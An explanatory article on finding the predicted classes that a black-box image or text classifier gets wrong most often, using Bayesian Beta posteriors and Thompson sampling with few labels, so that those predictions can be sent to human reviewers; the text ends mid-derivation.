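# Finding the predicted classes a black-box classifier gets wrong most often, and sending those predictions to human reviewers

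## Why would anyone send a model's predictions to people class by class?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to a kind of animal, a news story to a topic, or a scan to a diagnosis. Classifiers make mistakes, so organisations that use them often have people handle some of the cases. People are slow and expensive, so someone has to choose which cases they get. One simple way is to make a short list of the predicted classes that are often wrong, send people every case where the program predicts a class on that list, and accept the program's prediction for the rest.

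Sending predictions to people class by class makes sense because a model can be much more accurate when it predicts some classes than others. Ji (2020), in *Label-efficient Bayesian Assessment of Black-box Classifiers*, tested ResNet-110, a neural network for recognising images, on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in 100 classes. The network was right on 74% of them overall. It was right about 96% of the time when it predicted "keyboard" and about 95% of the time for "sunflower" and "motorcycle", but only about half the time for "seal" and "otter" and 43% of the time for "lizard".

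Someone who knows only the overall accuracy, 74%, has to trust "lizard" and "keyboard" predictions equally. If they also know the accuracy for each class, they can accept the "keyboard" predictions without checking them and get a second opinion on the "lizard" predictions.

### What the user of a model can see

Those percentages are grouped by predicted class, which is the class the model outputs, rather than by true class, which is what the photograph shows. The two groupings can give very different numbers. Suppose a test set holds 100 photographs of lizards, and another model outputs "lizard" for just ten photographs, all correctly. Its accuracy on lizards is 10% by true class but 100% by predicted class, so nobody needs to check the photographs it labels "lizard". The 90 lizards it missed have other labels, perhaps "snake" or "crocodile", and lower the accuracy of those predictions. A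 rule for dividing the work has to use the predicted class, because nobody knows the true class of a new photograph when it arrives.

Published figures on uneven classifiers are often grouped by true class rather than predicted class, so they can't be used to list suspect predictions. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, tested ResNet-50, a relative of the network above, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They report that it gets every photograph right in its best class and 16% right in its worst. This is still good evidence that the unevenness isn't limited to one small dataset, and that rare classes don't fully explain it, because the training data were balanced across classes. Zhu and colleagues link the gap to variety within classes, since the photographs in a hard class differ more from one another in the network's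 internal representation than those in an easy class.

Their remedy requires changing how the network trains, and many users cannot do that. They have a black box, a fixed model whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose workings and training data they cannot. The typical case is a model that a company hosts in the cloud and sells by the prediction, and Ji mentions legal, economic and competitive reasons for withholding the details from customers. A customer cannot retrain such a model to fix its errors on a class like lizards. The customer can only choose, for each prediction, whether to accept it or have a person decide instead, a choice called routing.

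Classifiers usually output a score along with the class, which is the probability the model assigns to that class. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies this definition to robots, so that 80% of all attempts with a reported confidence of 80% should succeed. If scores were calibrated within every predicted class, one could find the classes with the most frequent errors just by averaging the scores in each class. For example, the average score of all the "lizard" predictions would give their accuracy.

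This isn't possible with ResNet-110. Its scores on CIFAR-100 average 84%, ten points above its real accuracy, and about 60% of its predictions have a score above 0.9. When Ji sorted the predictions into ten bands by score, accuracy was below the average score in every band. Classes with low accuracy also tended to be less well calibrated, which is a worse problem here because those are the classes where users most need reliable scores.

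Newer models have a similar problem, although labelled data can fix much of it. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error of a strong ImageNet model. This is the gap between average score and accuracy within groups of similarly scored predictions, averaged across groups weighted by size. The error was 0.26. They then divided the model's raw outputs by a single number fitted on half of the labelled validation photographs, and the error on the other half fell to 0.03. A similar correction reduced a language model's error on multiple-choice questions from 0.18 to 0.09. But because a single number corrects the scores for all classes at once, the scores for "lizard" can still be too high and those for "keyboard" too low, with the errors cancelling in the average. To be sure about a particular class, someone has to check predictions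 of that class against the truth.

### Two budgets

To check a model's "lizard" predictions, a person who knows lizards has to label each photograph by whether it shows one. The labelling budget is the number of such labels an organisation can buy to measure the model, before or during use. The review budget is the share of predictions that people can take over from the model once it is in use.

The labelling budget and the review budget are easy to confuse because both are spent on skilled people's time, quite possibly the same people's, and Ji's dissertation calls each of them a "budget" within a few paragraphs. If a hospital buys a model for reading scans and pays specialists to diagnose 500 old scans so that it can compare their answers with the model's, it is spending its labelling budget. If the specialists then read one new scan in ten for as long as the model is in service, that comes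 out of the review budget. The hospital can use the 500 labels to learn something about every later scan with the same predicted diagnosis, whereas a review settles only the scan being reviewed.

Labels and reviewers' decisions also differ in how far they can be trusted. Ji treats a label as the truth, supplied by what the field calls an oracle, but a reviewer can be wrong. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), which studies review of a fixed model's predictions, gives a reviewer's mistake the same penalty as the model's. That seems right, since the patient or customer bears the same consequence either way.

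Other papers use "budget" in different senses. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) already have the true labels. Their budget limits how often a training procedure consults the experts while it learns which expert should get which case. They match the accuracy of the standard procedure with fewer than 40% of the consultations, but this doesn't affect how many cases the experts take afterwards. Yu and colleagues use "budget" to mean the fixed number of cases that people can review once the model is in use. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) also uses it for review at that stage, and compares ways of ranking a language model's answers for checking in several settings, including one with a review budget of 20%.

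### The rule and where it came from

Ji's rule selects the m predicted classes for which the model is least accurate. Whenever the model predicts one of these classes, a more accurate predictor, such as a person, makes the decision instead. In Ji's example, there are 100 equally likely classes, as in CIFAR-100, and people can take 10% of the cases, so m is 10.

For ResNet-110, based on all 10,000 test labels, the ten classes on the list would be lizard, seal, otter, shrew, boy, bear, woman, couch, shark and baby. The model classifies every photograph first. If it predicts a class on the list, a person's decision replaces the prediction; otherwise the prediction stands and nobody looks at the photograph. The list stays the same until somebody measures the model again.

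Much of the appeal is practical. Once the list exists, the rule needs no scores, so it works even when the scores are poor or the supplier withholds them. A manager can print the list, explain it to an auditor, and use it to plan staffing. Six of the ten classes here are animals, which suggests hiring reviewers who can identify animals. The drawback is that the rule treats all predictions of a class alike. Reviewers receive the 43% of "lizard" predictions that are correct along with the wrong ones, and they never see the 4% of "keyboard" predictions that are wrong.

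The idea came from Disi Ji, Robert Logan and Padhraic Smyth in computer science and Mark Steyvers in cognitive sciences, all at the University of California, Irvine. *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers* (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2020), a preprint from February 2020, set out the rule and the 100-class example. Ji's dissertation repeated both later that year in almost the same words. The conference version of the preprint appeared under the same title in the proceedings of AAAI, a large artificial-intelligence conference (Ji, Logan and colleagues, 2021).

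Passing doubtful cases to people was already an old idea. Yu and colleagues trace it to Chow's "reject option", under which a classifier makes no automatic decision when its confidence is low. For task allocation, Ji cites *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), in which Raghu, Blumer and colleagues divided photographs of diabetic patients' eyes between an algorithm and doctors and made fewer errors than either alone. The Irvine group wanted to measure a black box using few labels, and the routing rule explained why somebody might want to find the ten worst classes in particular. Their experiments therefore test how quickly a method finds those classes. In the preprint, the group left to future work where people are likely to be more accurate than the model. The rule thus entered the literature as a motivating example, and the case for it has to combine several separate pieces of evidence.

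### What has to be true for the rule to help

Sending predictions to people class by class helps only if accuracy differs between predicted classes, and on some problems it barely does. Of the five datasets Ji measured, accuracy varied widely between classes on CIFAR-100, ImageNet and 20 Newsgroups (texts on 20 topics). On SVHN (photographs of house numbers), it was between roughly 94% and 98% for all ten digits, and on DBpedia (encyclopedia entries in 14 classes), it ranged from about 96% to nearly 100%. If people reviewed the SVHN predictions for the digit with the lowest accuracy, about 19 in 20 would already be correct.

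An organisation also has to be able to measure the differences between classes at a tolerable cost. Ji had about 100 labels for each predicted class on CIFAR-100. Buying 1,000 labels for randomly drawn photographs gives only about ten per class, too few to distinguish a class at 50% accuracy from one at 60%. The task is easier because the rule only requires identifying which classes belong on the list, not estimating each class's accuracy precisely. Ji points out that this changes where the labels should go. Most should go to classes that look close to the bottom, and very few to "keyboard".

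Then the people have to do better than the model on the cases they receive. Yu and colleagues give the exact condition. Take any fixed set of cases, S, out of n in total, and let a be the reviewers' accuracy on S. Nothing changes outside S. Inside it, the reviewers' share of correct answers replaces the model's. The change in overall accuracy is therefore

(|S| / n) × (a − the model's accuracy on S),

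where |S| is the number of cases in the set. Review raises accuracy if a is larger than the model's accuracy on those same cases, and lowers it if a is smaller.

A person reviewing "lizard" predictions only has to beat 43% accuracy to improve the results, but the break-even point can be much higher elsewhere. Yu and colleagues used a model that predicts from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River is above 18°C on a given day, which is too warm for salmon. In their test of this condition, the break-even point was about 93%. Their measurements showed the gain turning into a loss somewhere between 95% and 90% reviewer accuracy, so even a reviewer who was right nine times in ten would have made the results worse.

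The condition concerns accuracy on the cases in S, which a reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't reliably predict. If the network misclassifies a photograph of an otter because of, say, blur or low resolution, a person may well misclassify it too. If θ_k is the model's accuracy when it predicts class k, and h_k is people's accuracy on the same cases, then h_k − θ_k is the human advantage for that class. Ji's rule ranks classes by θ_k alone and assumes that people are more accurate than the model. If people do about equally well on every class, ranking by θ_k also ranks classes by human advantage. Otherwise, the class with the lowest θ_k may be one where a person adds very little.

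## What is the accuracy of a predicted class, and how well can a few labels reveal it?

The accuracy of predicted class k is the conditional probability

θ_k = P(y = k | ŷ = k),

where y is the true class of a case and ŷ (pronounced "y-hat") is the class the model predicts. The vertical bar means "given that", so θ_k is the probability that a case belongs to class k given that the model has predicted k. Machine-learning researchers call this precision, and medical researchers call it positive predictive value. Swapping the two sides of the bar gives recall, P(ŷ = k | y = k), the probability that the model predicts k when the case belongs to k. The medical name for recall is sensitivity.

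### Precision and recall can put classes in opposite orders

Suppose a model classifies 300 photographs, 100 each of lizards, snakes and crocodiles. The table below, a confusion matrix, shows how many photographs of each true class received each prediction.

| True class | Predicted "lizard" | Predicted "snake" | Predicted "crocodile" | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 90 | 4 | 6 | 90% |
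| Snake | 36 | 60 | 4 | 60% |
| Crocodile | 24 | 1 | 75 | 75% |
| **Precision (θ_k)** | 60% | 92% | 88% | |

Recall is the number of correct predictions for a class divided by its row total, and precision is the same number divided by its column total. Recall is highest for lizards and lowest for snakes, but precision is highest for "snake" and lowest for "lizard", because the model predicts "lizard" 150 times when only 100 photographs show one.

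Precision is the right measure for choosing which class to send to reviewers, because the true class is unknown when a prediction is routed. The class with the lowest precision is "lizard", and its 150 predictions include 60 of the model's 75 errors, among them 36 of the 40 snakes the model missed. If a manager chose the class with the lowest recall instead, reviewers would get the 65 "snake" predictions, 60 of which are already right.

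Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 2*, made the same argument about medical tests. A doctor who bases a diagnosis on a test result needs to know how likely that diagnosis is to be correct. In their example, a liver scan had a sensitivity of about 90%, and 231 of the 263 patients with abnormal scans had abnormal livers, a precision of 88%. The two figures are close only because 75% of the patients had the abnormality. They calculate that precision would fall to 45%, with the same sensitivity, in a clinic where 25% had it.

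Bayes' rule gives the link between the two quantities:

θ_k = recall × P(y = k) / P(ŷ = k).

For "lizard" in the table, this is 0.90 × 100/150 = 0.60. An organisation can count how often a model predicts each class without buying labels, but it usually doesn't know how common each true class is among its own cases, so a supplier's recall figures are not enough to work out θ_k. The organisation has to measure θ_k on cases from the place where it will use the model, and again if the mix of classes changes.

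### From a few labels to a range of plausible accuracies

To estimate θ_k, someone draws n cases at random from those where the model predicts k, has an expert label them, and counts the number r that the model got right. The obvious estimate is r/n. If 6 of 10 "lizard" predictions are right, the estimate is 60%, but with only ten labels, chance can move the estimate far from the true accuracy. A class with a true accuracy of 60% gives exactly 6 correct predictions out of 10 about 25% of the time, while a class at 40% does so about 11% of the time and a class at 80% about 9%.

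Ji and colleagues handle this by giving the unknown accuracy a probability distribution. The distribution before any labels is the prior, and the distribution after them is the posterior. For the prior they use a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at θ is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1),

where a and b set the shape. If the true accuracy is θ, the probability of a particular sequence of r right and n − r wrong predictions is θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n−r). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, and the exponents add:

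θ^(a+r−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+n−r−1).

The posterior is another Beta curve, with a + r in place of a and b + n − r in place of b. The update therefore only adds the number of right predictions to a and the number of wrong ones to b. The posterior mean is (a + r) / (a + b + n).

Under the flat prior, Beta(1,1), every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If 6 of 10 labeled predictions are right, the posterior is Beta(7,5), with a mean of 0.58 and a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.83. The mean is slightly below 0.60 because the prior has the same effect as two extra labeled predictions, one right and one wrong. If 60 of 100 are right, the posterior is Beta(61,41) and the interval narrows to about 0.50 to 0.69. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of labels, so halving it takes about four times as many.

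We can use the same posteriors to compare classes. Suppose the model is right on 6 of 10 checked "lizard" predictions and 5 of 10 checked "seal" predictions. The probability that "seal" is the less accurate class is then only about 67%. If the model is right on 60 of 100 and 50 of 100 instead, the probability rises to about 92%.

All of this assumes that each label is an independent draw, which is false if the labelled cases come in clusters, such as several scans of one patient. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) reports simulations of a classifier with 88% accuracy on clustered cases. When all the cases in a cluster were equally correlated, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 41% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, and 27% of the time at 0.8. Intervals that allowed for the clusters contained it 92% to 93% of the time. The Beta update also assumes independent labels, so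 its intervals would be too narrow as well. A simple precaution is to label only one scan per patient.

### Priors from the model's scores

A flat prior ignores the model's scores, which cost nothing. A user can average the scores of all the unlabelled "lizard" predictions before buying a single label. Ji and colleagues call this average s and use the prior

Beta(N₀s, N₀(1 − s)), with N₀ = 2.

The mean of this prior is s, and N₀ is the number of labels it counts for. If the "lizard" scores averaged 0.70, the prior would be Beta(1.4, 0.6). After 6 correct predictions out of 10, the posterior would be Beta(7.4, 4.6), with a mean of 0.62 instead of 0.58 under the flat prior.

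Priors matter most when labels are very scarce. If all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had the same accuracy, 74%, and someone labelled two predictions from each, both predictions would be wrong by chance in about seven classes. Raw shares would put those seven at the bottom of the table, at 0%. With the score prior just described, a class with two wrong predictions out of two gets an estimate of 35%, which is still low but allows for bad luck.

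But the scores can be wrong. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-110's scores are ten points too high on average. The posterior mean is a weighted average of s and the observed share, with weight N₀/(N₀ + n) on s. With N₀ = 2, a ten-point error in s makes the estimate five points too high after two labels, about 1.7 after ten, and 0.2 after a hundred. A stronger prior would need many more labels to correct. With N₀ = 100, the estimate would still be about nine points too high after ten labels.

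If the scores were too high by the same amount in every class, the order of the classes would stay the same, and so would the list of the worst ones. Errors that vary by class are more harmful because they can change the order. Low-accuracy classes tend to have the least reliable scores, so the prior is likely to be furthest off for the classes that belong on the list. The prior still helps when the order is roughly right. When Ji and colleagues looked for the least accurate classes, the score prior was useful on ImageNet, where the order of the average scores closely matched the order of the classes by accuracy. It was less useful on SVHN, where the ten digits differ in accuracy by only a few points and the scores are more likely to put them in the wrong order.

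There is a newer way to use scores that corrects for their bias directly. It is called prediction-powered inference, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. Applied to one predicted class, with the score as the prediction of whether the model is right, the estimate is

λ × (mean score of the unlabelled cases) + (share of labelled cases that are right − λ × their mean score).

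Suppose the unlabelled "lizard" predictions have a mean score of 0.70, and the ten labelled ones have a mean score of 0.75 but only six are right. With λ = 1, the estimate is 0.70 + (0.60 − 0.75) = 0.55. The term in brackets corrects for the average error in the scores, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even when the scores are biased. Setting λ to 0 ignores the scores and gives the share of labelled predictions that are right, 0.60.

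The best value of λ depends on how closely the scores track the truth, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that this has to be estimated from the same scarce labels. With only five or ten labels in a class, that estimate is likely to be poor, so a prior with a small fixed weight looks safer, even though it leaves some bias.

### ResNet-110 with 10,000 labels

Ji applied the flat prior to each of the 100 predicted classes of ResNet-110 and updated it with the entire CIFAR-100 test set. The estimated accuracies run from 43% for "lizard" to 96% for "keyboard", and they are quite uncertain even with about 100 labels per class. For the most accurate classes, such as "keyboard" and "sunflower", Ji could say with confidence only that accuracy is between about 87% and 98%.

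The estimates at the bottom of the table are also close together, with nine of the ten least accurate classes between 50% and 58%. "Baby", the last of the ten, is at 58%, and with about 100 labels its interval runs from roughly 48% to 67%. A user with this many labels could be sure that "baby" predictions are much less reliable than "keyboard" predictions, but not that "baby" is one of the ten least accurate classes.

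Ji and colleagues estimated the probability that "lizard" is the least accurate class by drawing one random accuracy from each of the 100 posteriors, noting which class had the lowest, and repeating this 10,000 times. "Lizard" was lowest in 68% of the rounds, so there is about a one in three chance that some other class is worse. It is less clear which class is the most accurate, since "keyboard", "sunflower" and "motorcycle" each have a probability of around 0.3.

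Ji and colleagues also report an 82% probability that the network is less accurate when it predicts "woman" than when it predicts "man", and a 96% probability that it is less accurate on the group "human" than on the group "trees" (CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into 20 groups of five). Their supplement shows that these are actually the probabilities of a gap of more than five percentage points, because the researchers treat anything smaller as practically no difference.

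The probability of any gap at all is higher. The posteriors are Beta(280, 203) for "human" and Beta(351, 162) for "trees", with means of 58% and 68%, so the probability that "human" is the less accurate group is above 99.9%. The corresponding probability for "woman" and "man" is roughly 94%. The estimated gap is around ten points in both comparisons, but the result for the two groups is more certain because it uses 992 labels, compared with 187 for the two single classes.

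Merging classes into groups gives a more certain estimate of accuracy without more labels, but it can hide differences between classes that matter for routing. "Palm tree" is one of the five classes in the "trees" group, and the network's "palm tree" predictions are right 93% of the time. The group's accuracy is only 68%, so the other four classes must be far less accurate. If people reviewed every "trees" prediction, they would spend about a fifth of their time on "palm tree" predictions that hardly need review.

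### Why ranks are less certain than accuracies

A list of the m worst classes depends on how the classes rank, and we can use the same random draws to estimate how uncertain each rank is. Ji and colleagues took this method from *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 1998). In each round, we draw an accuracy for every class and rank the classes by the drawn values. After 10,000 rounds, each class has 10,000 ranks, and the middle 95% of them form an interval for its true rank.

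Marshall and Spiegelhalter explain it with three imaginary clinics, A, B and C, with success rates of 4%, 5% and 6% and overlapping intervals. Clinic A, which has the lowest rate, came last in 74% of the rounds but first in 9%. Clinic C has the highest rate but came first in only 70%.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter then ranked 52 real British fertility clinics by live birth rate. Eighteen clinics differed significantly from the national average, yet they could confidently place only one in the bottom quarter. One clinic near the middle had carried out 1,315 treatments, and its rank could still have been anything from 15th to 36th from the bottom. The ranks of small clinics were even less certain. One was sixth from the top with a success rate of 21.5%, but it had carried out only 82 treatments, and they could not confidently place it even in the top half. A predicted class in CIFAR-100 has about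 as many labels as that clinic had treatments.

Ranks are so uncertain because a class's rank depends on the accuracy of every other class as well as its own. The uncertainty is greater when many classes have similar accuracies. In CIFAR-100, the accuracies of the 100 classes span 53 percentage points, so neighbours are about half a point apart on average. With 100 labels, a class at 74% has an interval of about nine points on either side. If the classes were evenly spaced, a nine-point change would move it past 17 others.

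One response is to report an expected rank, which is an average, instead of a place in the table. Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg (2009), in *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables*, calculated expected ranks for 13 Dutch clinics, allowing for chance. The ranks ran from 1.4 to 11.9 instead of 1 to 13, and clinics that performed about equally well got similar values. They also calculated the table's "rankability", the share of the variation between clinics that comes from true differences rather than chance. A table of the ten SVHN digits based on a few labels per digit would have very low rankability.

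For routing, though, whether a class is among the bottom m matters more than its exact rank. The share of rounds in which a class is in the bottom m is the probability that it belongs on the list. A class with a 99% probability can go on the list, but one at 50% needs more labels unless its accuracy is so close to its neighbours' that including it or not makes little difference.

### Errors with two, five and ten labels per class

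Few organisations can buy 10,000 labels. To see how much worse the estimates get with fewer, Ji and colleagues drew small samples from each test set 1,000 times and compared the estimated accuracies with those from the full set. They report the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across classes, with more weight given to classes the model predicts often. The errors below are in percentage points.

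| Dataset | Labels per class (average) | Total labels | Flat prior | Score prior | Score prior with active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 2 | 200 | 30.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5 | 500 | 20.5 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 1,000 | 13.3 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| ImageNet | 2 | 2,000 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| ImageNet | 5 | 5,000 | 18.8 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| ImageNet | 10 | 10,000 | 11.8 | 9.5 | 9.4 |

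The score prior halves the error at two labels per class, but the comparison probably overstates how useful the scores are. Ji and colleagues describe their baseline as a flat prior, yet its errors are about as large as those from using the raw share of correct predictions. On CIFAR-100, the mean of the posterior under a true flat prior, Beta(1,1), should be off by only about 20 points at two labels per class and about 12 at ten. If so, most of the improvement at two labels comes from having any prior, and the scores contribute about five points there and only about one point at ten labels.

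With an error of 11 points, we can distinguish "lizard" from "keyboard", but we can't tell which of the classes between 50% and 60% are the ten worst. On SVHN, the error with the score prior is still 4.7 points at ten labels per class, which is more than the gap between the best and worst digits. Extra labels can even coincide with a larger error. On DBpedia, the error with the score prior rose from 2.0 points at two labels per class to 2.3 at five, presumably because the scores were already close to the truth and a few labels mostly added noise.

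Other methods for saving labels don't remove the difficulty, because many of them estimate one figure for a whole model. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tests its method with 20, 50 or 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples, estimating measures such as overall accuracy. Using that many labels for each predicted class of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, would require 2,000 to 10,000 labels.

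In the last column of the table, Ji and colleagues chose which class to label next by Thompson sampling, which uses random draws from the posteriors. This hardly changed the errors, and slightly increased them on CIFAR-100. Across all five datasets, active selection improved 11 of the 15 results. The gains were mostly small because an even split of the labels is already close to ideal for estimating every class well. The ideal number of labels for a class is proportional to √(p_k θ_k(1 − θ_k)), where p_k is the share of predictions that fall in class k. If the classes are predicted equally often, "lizard" at 43% accuracy should get about two and a half times as many labels as "keyboard" at 96%, but only about 13% more than a class at 74%.

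## How are the m worst classes found with as few labels as possible?

Splitting the labels evenly across classes is close to ideal for estimating the accuracy of every class, but finding the m worst classes takes fewer labels if labelling stops for any class that clearly isn't one of them.

### Where the labels should go

If the user wants only the single worst class, the target is

k* = argmin_k θ_k,

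which means the class k with the smallest accuracy θ_k. (Ji and colleagues write this as g* = argmin_g θ_g, with g for "group", because the same methods work for other ways of dividing up the cases.) For a list of m classes, put the accuracies in order,

θ_(1) ≤ θ_(2) ≤ … ≤ θ_(K),

where K is the number of classes. The target is the set of classes with accuracies θ_(1) to θ_(m). Their order within the set doesn't matter, only the boundary between θ_(m) and θ_(m+1).

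Suppose a model has 40 equally common predicted classes with accuracies one percentage point apart, from 50% to 89%, and m is 10. The 10 worst classes are those from 50% to 59%. For estimation, the ideal number of labels for each class is proportional to √(p_k θ_k(1 − θ_k)), as before. For identification, each class needs enough labels to separate it from the nearest class on the other side of the boundary, and that number is roughly proportional to one over the square of the gap between their accuracies. The table compares the two allocations, with the labels for the 89% class counted as 1 in each column.

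| Accuracy of the class | Labels for estimation | Gap across the boundary (points) | Labels for identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 59% | 1.6 | 1 | 900 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1 | 900 |
| 75% | 1.4 | 16 | 3.5 |
| 89% | 1 | 30 | 1 |

The class with 50% accuracy is the worst, but it needs only a hundredth as many labels as the class with 59% because it clearly belongs on the list. Ji notes that the size of a class also stops mattering.

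The user can't compute this allocation in advance because it depends on the class accuracies, which the labels are needed to estimate. The user has to label a few predictions from every class first, then label more from the classes that seem close to the boundary between the m worst and the rest.

This is easier if the organisation fixes an accuracy threshold instead of the length of the list, for example by sending people every class that is right less than 60% of the time. Mukherjee and Moharir (2026), in *Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits*, describe an algorithm called APT for such problems. For each class it computes

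√n_k × |estimated accuracy − threshold|,

where n_k is the number of labels so far, and it labels next a case from the class with the smallest value. With a threshold of 60%, a class estimated at 50% from 4 labels has a value of 0.20, and a class estimated at 55% from 25 labels has a value of 0.25. The first class gets the next label even though it looks further from the threshold, because 4 labels say so little about it. The drawback of a threshold is that the list can turn out longer than the reviewers can handle.

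### Classes as slot machines

When the list has a fixed length, the boundary between the classes on it and the rest is unknown, and the Irvine group treats the search as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out, and has to divide a limited number of pulls between machines that have paid well so far (exploitation) and machines that are still unfamiliar (exploration).

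In the labelling problem, each predicted class is an arm and each label is one pull. The expert labels a random case that the model assigned to that class, which shows whether the prediction was right or wrong. The user therefore needs a pool of unlabelled cases with the model's predictions attached, large enough to supply another "lizard" prediction whenever one is needed.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, decides which arm to pull by drawing random numbers. To find the least accurate class, it repeats five steps:

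1. For every class k, draw one value θ̃_k from the current Beta posterior for that class.
2. Pick the class with the lowest draw.
3. Choose at random an unlabelled case for which the model predicts that class.
4. Have an expert label it.
5. Add 1 to the first number of that class's Beta posterior if the prediction was right, or to the second number if it was wrong.

A class with few labels has a wide posterior, so its draws vary a lot. Sometimes its draw is the lowest, and the class then gets another label. The posterior narrows as labels accumulate, so a clearly accurate class almost never has the lowest draw and rarely gets more labels, even without a rule for dropping it.

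In the language of bandits, step 2 picks the class with the highest expected reward, and Ji and colleagues define the reward as −θ̃_k. The reward is the same whether the label turns out right or wrong, so its expected value is simply

θ̃_k × (−θ̃_k) + (1 − θ̃_k) × (−θ̃_k) = −θ̃_k.

If the gambler instead earned one unit for each wrong prediction found, the expected reward would be 1 − θ̃_k and the choice would be the same. Thompson sampling for the worst class is therefore a way to find as many of the model's errors as possible.

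Ji and colleagues also tried two other standard bandit methods. Epsilon-greedy labels an example from the class that currently looks worst 90% of the time, and from a random class otherwise. A Bayesian upper-confidence-bound method gives each class an optimistic score from the edge of its posterior and labels an example from the class with the best score. Thompson sampling reached a correct ranking of the worst classes sooner than either. All their versions model the classes independently, so finding a run of wrong "seal" predictions doesn't change the posterior for "otter". A model that linked similar classes might need fewer labels, but they left that for later work.

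### One round with four classes

The method finds m classes instead of one by using multiple-play Thompson sampling, which changes only step 2. It now takes the m classes with the lowest draws and labels one case from each before updating.

Suppose m is 2 and an expert has already labelled six predictions from each of four classes. Each class started with a flat prior, Beta(1,1). The table shows one round with made-up draws and labels.

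| Class | Right so far | Posterior | Draw | New label | Posterior after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2 of 6 | Beta(3,5) | 0.41 | wrong | Beta(3,6) |
| Seal | 3 of 6 | Beta(4,4) | 0.58 | none | Beta(4,4) |
| Shark | 4 of 6 | Beta(5,3) | 0.49 | right | Beta(6,3) |
| Keyboard | 6 of 6 | Beta(7,1) | 0.90 | none | Beta(7,1) |

The two lowest draws are 0.41 for "lizard" and 0.49 for "shark", so those classes get the labels. "Seal" looks worse than "shark" so far, with a posterior mean of 50% against 63%. But with six labels each, the draw for "shark" falls below the draw for "seal" about 30% of the time, as it did here.

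The new label shows that the model's "shark" prediction was right, which raises the posterior mean for "shark" to 67%. The probability that "shark" is really the less accurate of the two drops from 30% to 23%. If the prediction had been wrong, the probability would have risen to 40%. After this round the provisional list is still "lizard" and "seal", and the method starts the next round with new draws.

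The label for "lizard" was less useful, because "lizard" already looked very likely to belong on the list and one more wrong prediction only confirmed it. Multiple-play Thompson sampling soon stops labelling classes like "keyboard", which are far above the boundary, but it keeps labelling the classes far below the boundary in nearly every round. With m = 10 and 1,000 labels there are 100 rounds, so a class like "lizard" could use close to 100 labels when far fewer would have been enough to show that it belongs on the list.

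### Two errors in the printed pseudo-code

Copying the published listings for these methods line by line would reproduce an error. Ji and colleagues give step-by-step listings for ordinary, multiple-play and top-two Thompson sampling (a variant designed for identification), and Ji reprints them in the dissertation. All three listings first pick a class, k̂, and draw a case from those the model assigns to k̂. They then count the prediction as right if the predicted class, ŷ, equals k̂, which is always true because the model had already assigned the case to k̂.

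The test should be whether the *true* label y equals k̂. As printed, the listings never use the expert's label and count every labelled prediction as correct, which raises the estimated accuracy of its class. A program written this way would label an example from a class with a low draw, raise that class's estimate, and move on to another, cycling through all the classes without ever finding the bad ones. The outline of the method in the main text correctly compares the true label with the prediction. The misprint is unlikely to have affected the published experiments, in which Thompson sampling found the worst classes much faster than random labelling did.

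The second error concerns top-two Thompson sampling, which sometimes draws again to choose a different class. In the text, it draws again with probability β, but in the listing it does so with probability 1 − β, which is how the method's inventor defined it. The group's experiments used β = 0.5, so the two versions were equivalent there. But the listing also uses β for one of the two numbers in the Beta prior. With a flat prior that number is 1, so a program that used a single variable for both would never draw again.

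### What theory guarantees for the multiple-play method

Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2015) introduced multiple-play Thompson sampling in *Optimal Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*. Ji and colleagues present it as a method for identifying the best m arms and mention that its regret is optimal. Neither fact guarantees that it finds the right list with the fewest labels, and Komiyama and colleagues did not prove that it does.

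Regret is the reward a gambler misses by not knowing the best arms from the start. If μ_i is the average reward of arm i, the regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = Σ_t (total μ of the m best arms − total μ of the m arms chosen in round t).

One of their examples is a website that fills several slots with advertisements and earns money per click. It loses some clicks every time it shows a weak advertisement, so it should experiment as little as possible. In the labelling problem, μ_i is a class's error rate, 1 − θ_i, and the regret is the number of errors the expert would have found by labelling only the m worst classes, minus the number found in practice. But a user who is measuring a model needs only the list of the m worst classes. The number of errors found along the way doesn't matter to that user, since labelling takes the expert's time whatever the labels show.

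The difference affects where the labels go. For a low regret, the method should rarely label a class outside the m worst. In the long run, the ideal number of labels for such a class i is only about

log T / d(μ_i, μ_m),

where μ_m is the error rate of the last class on the list and d measures how easily labels can tell two error rates apart:

d(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

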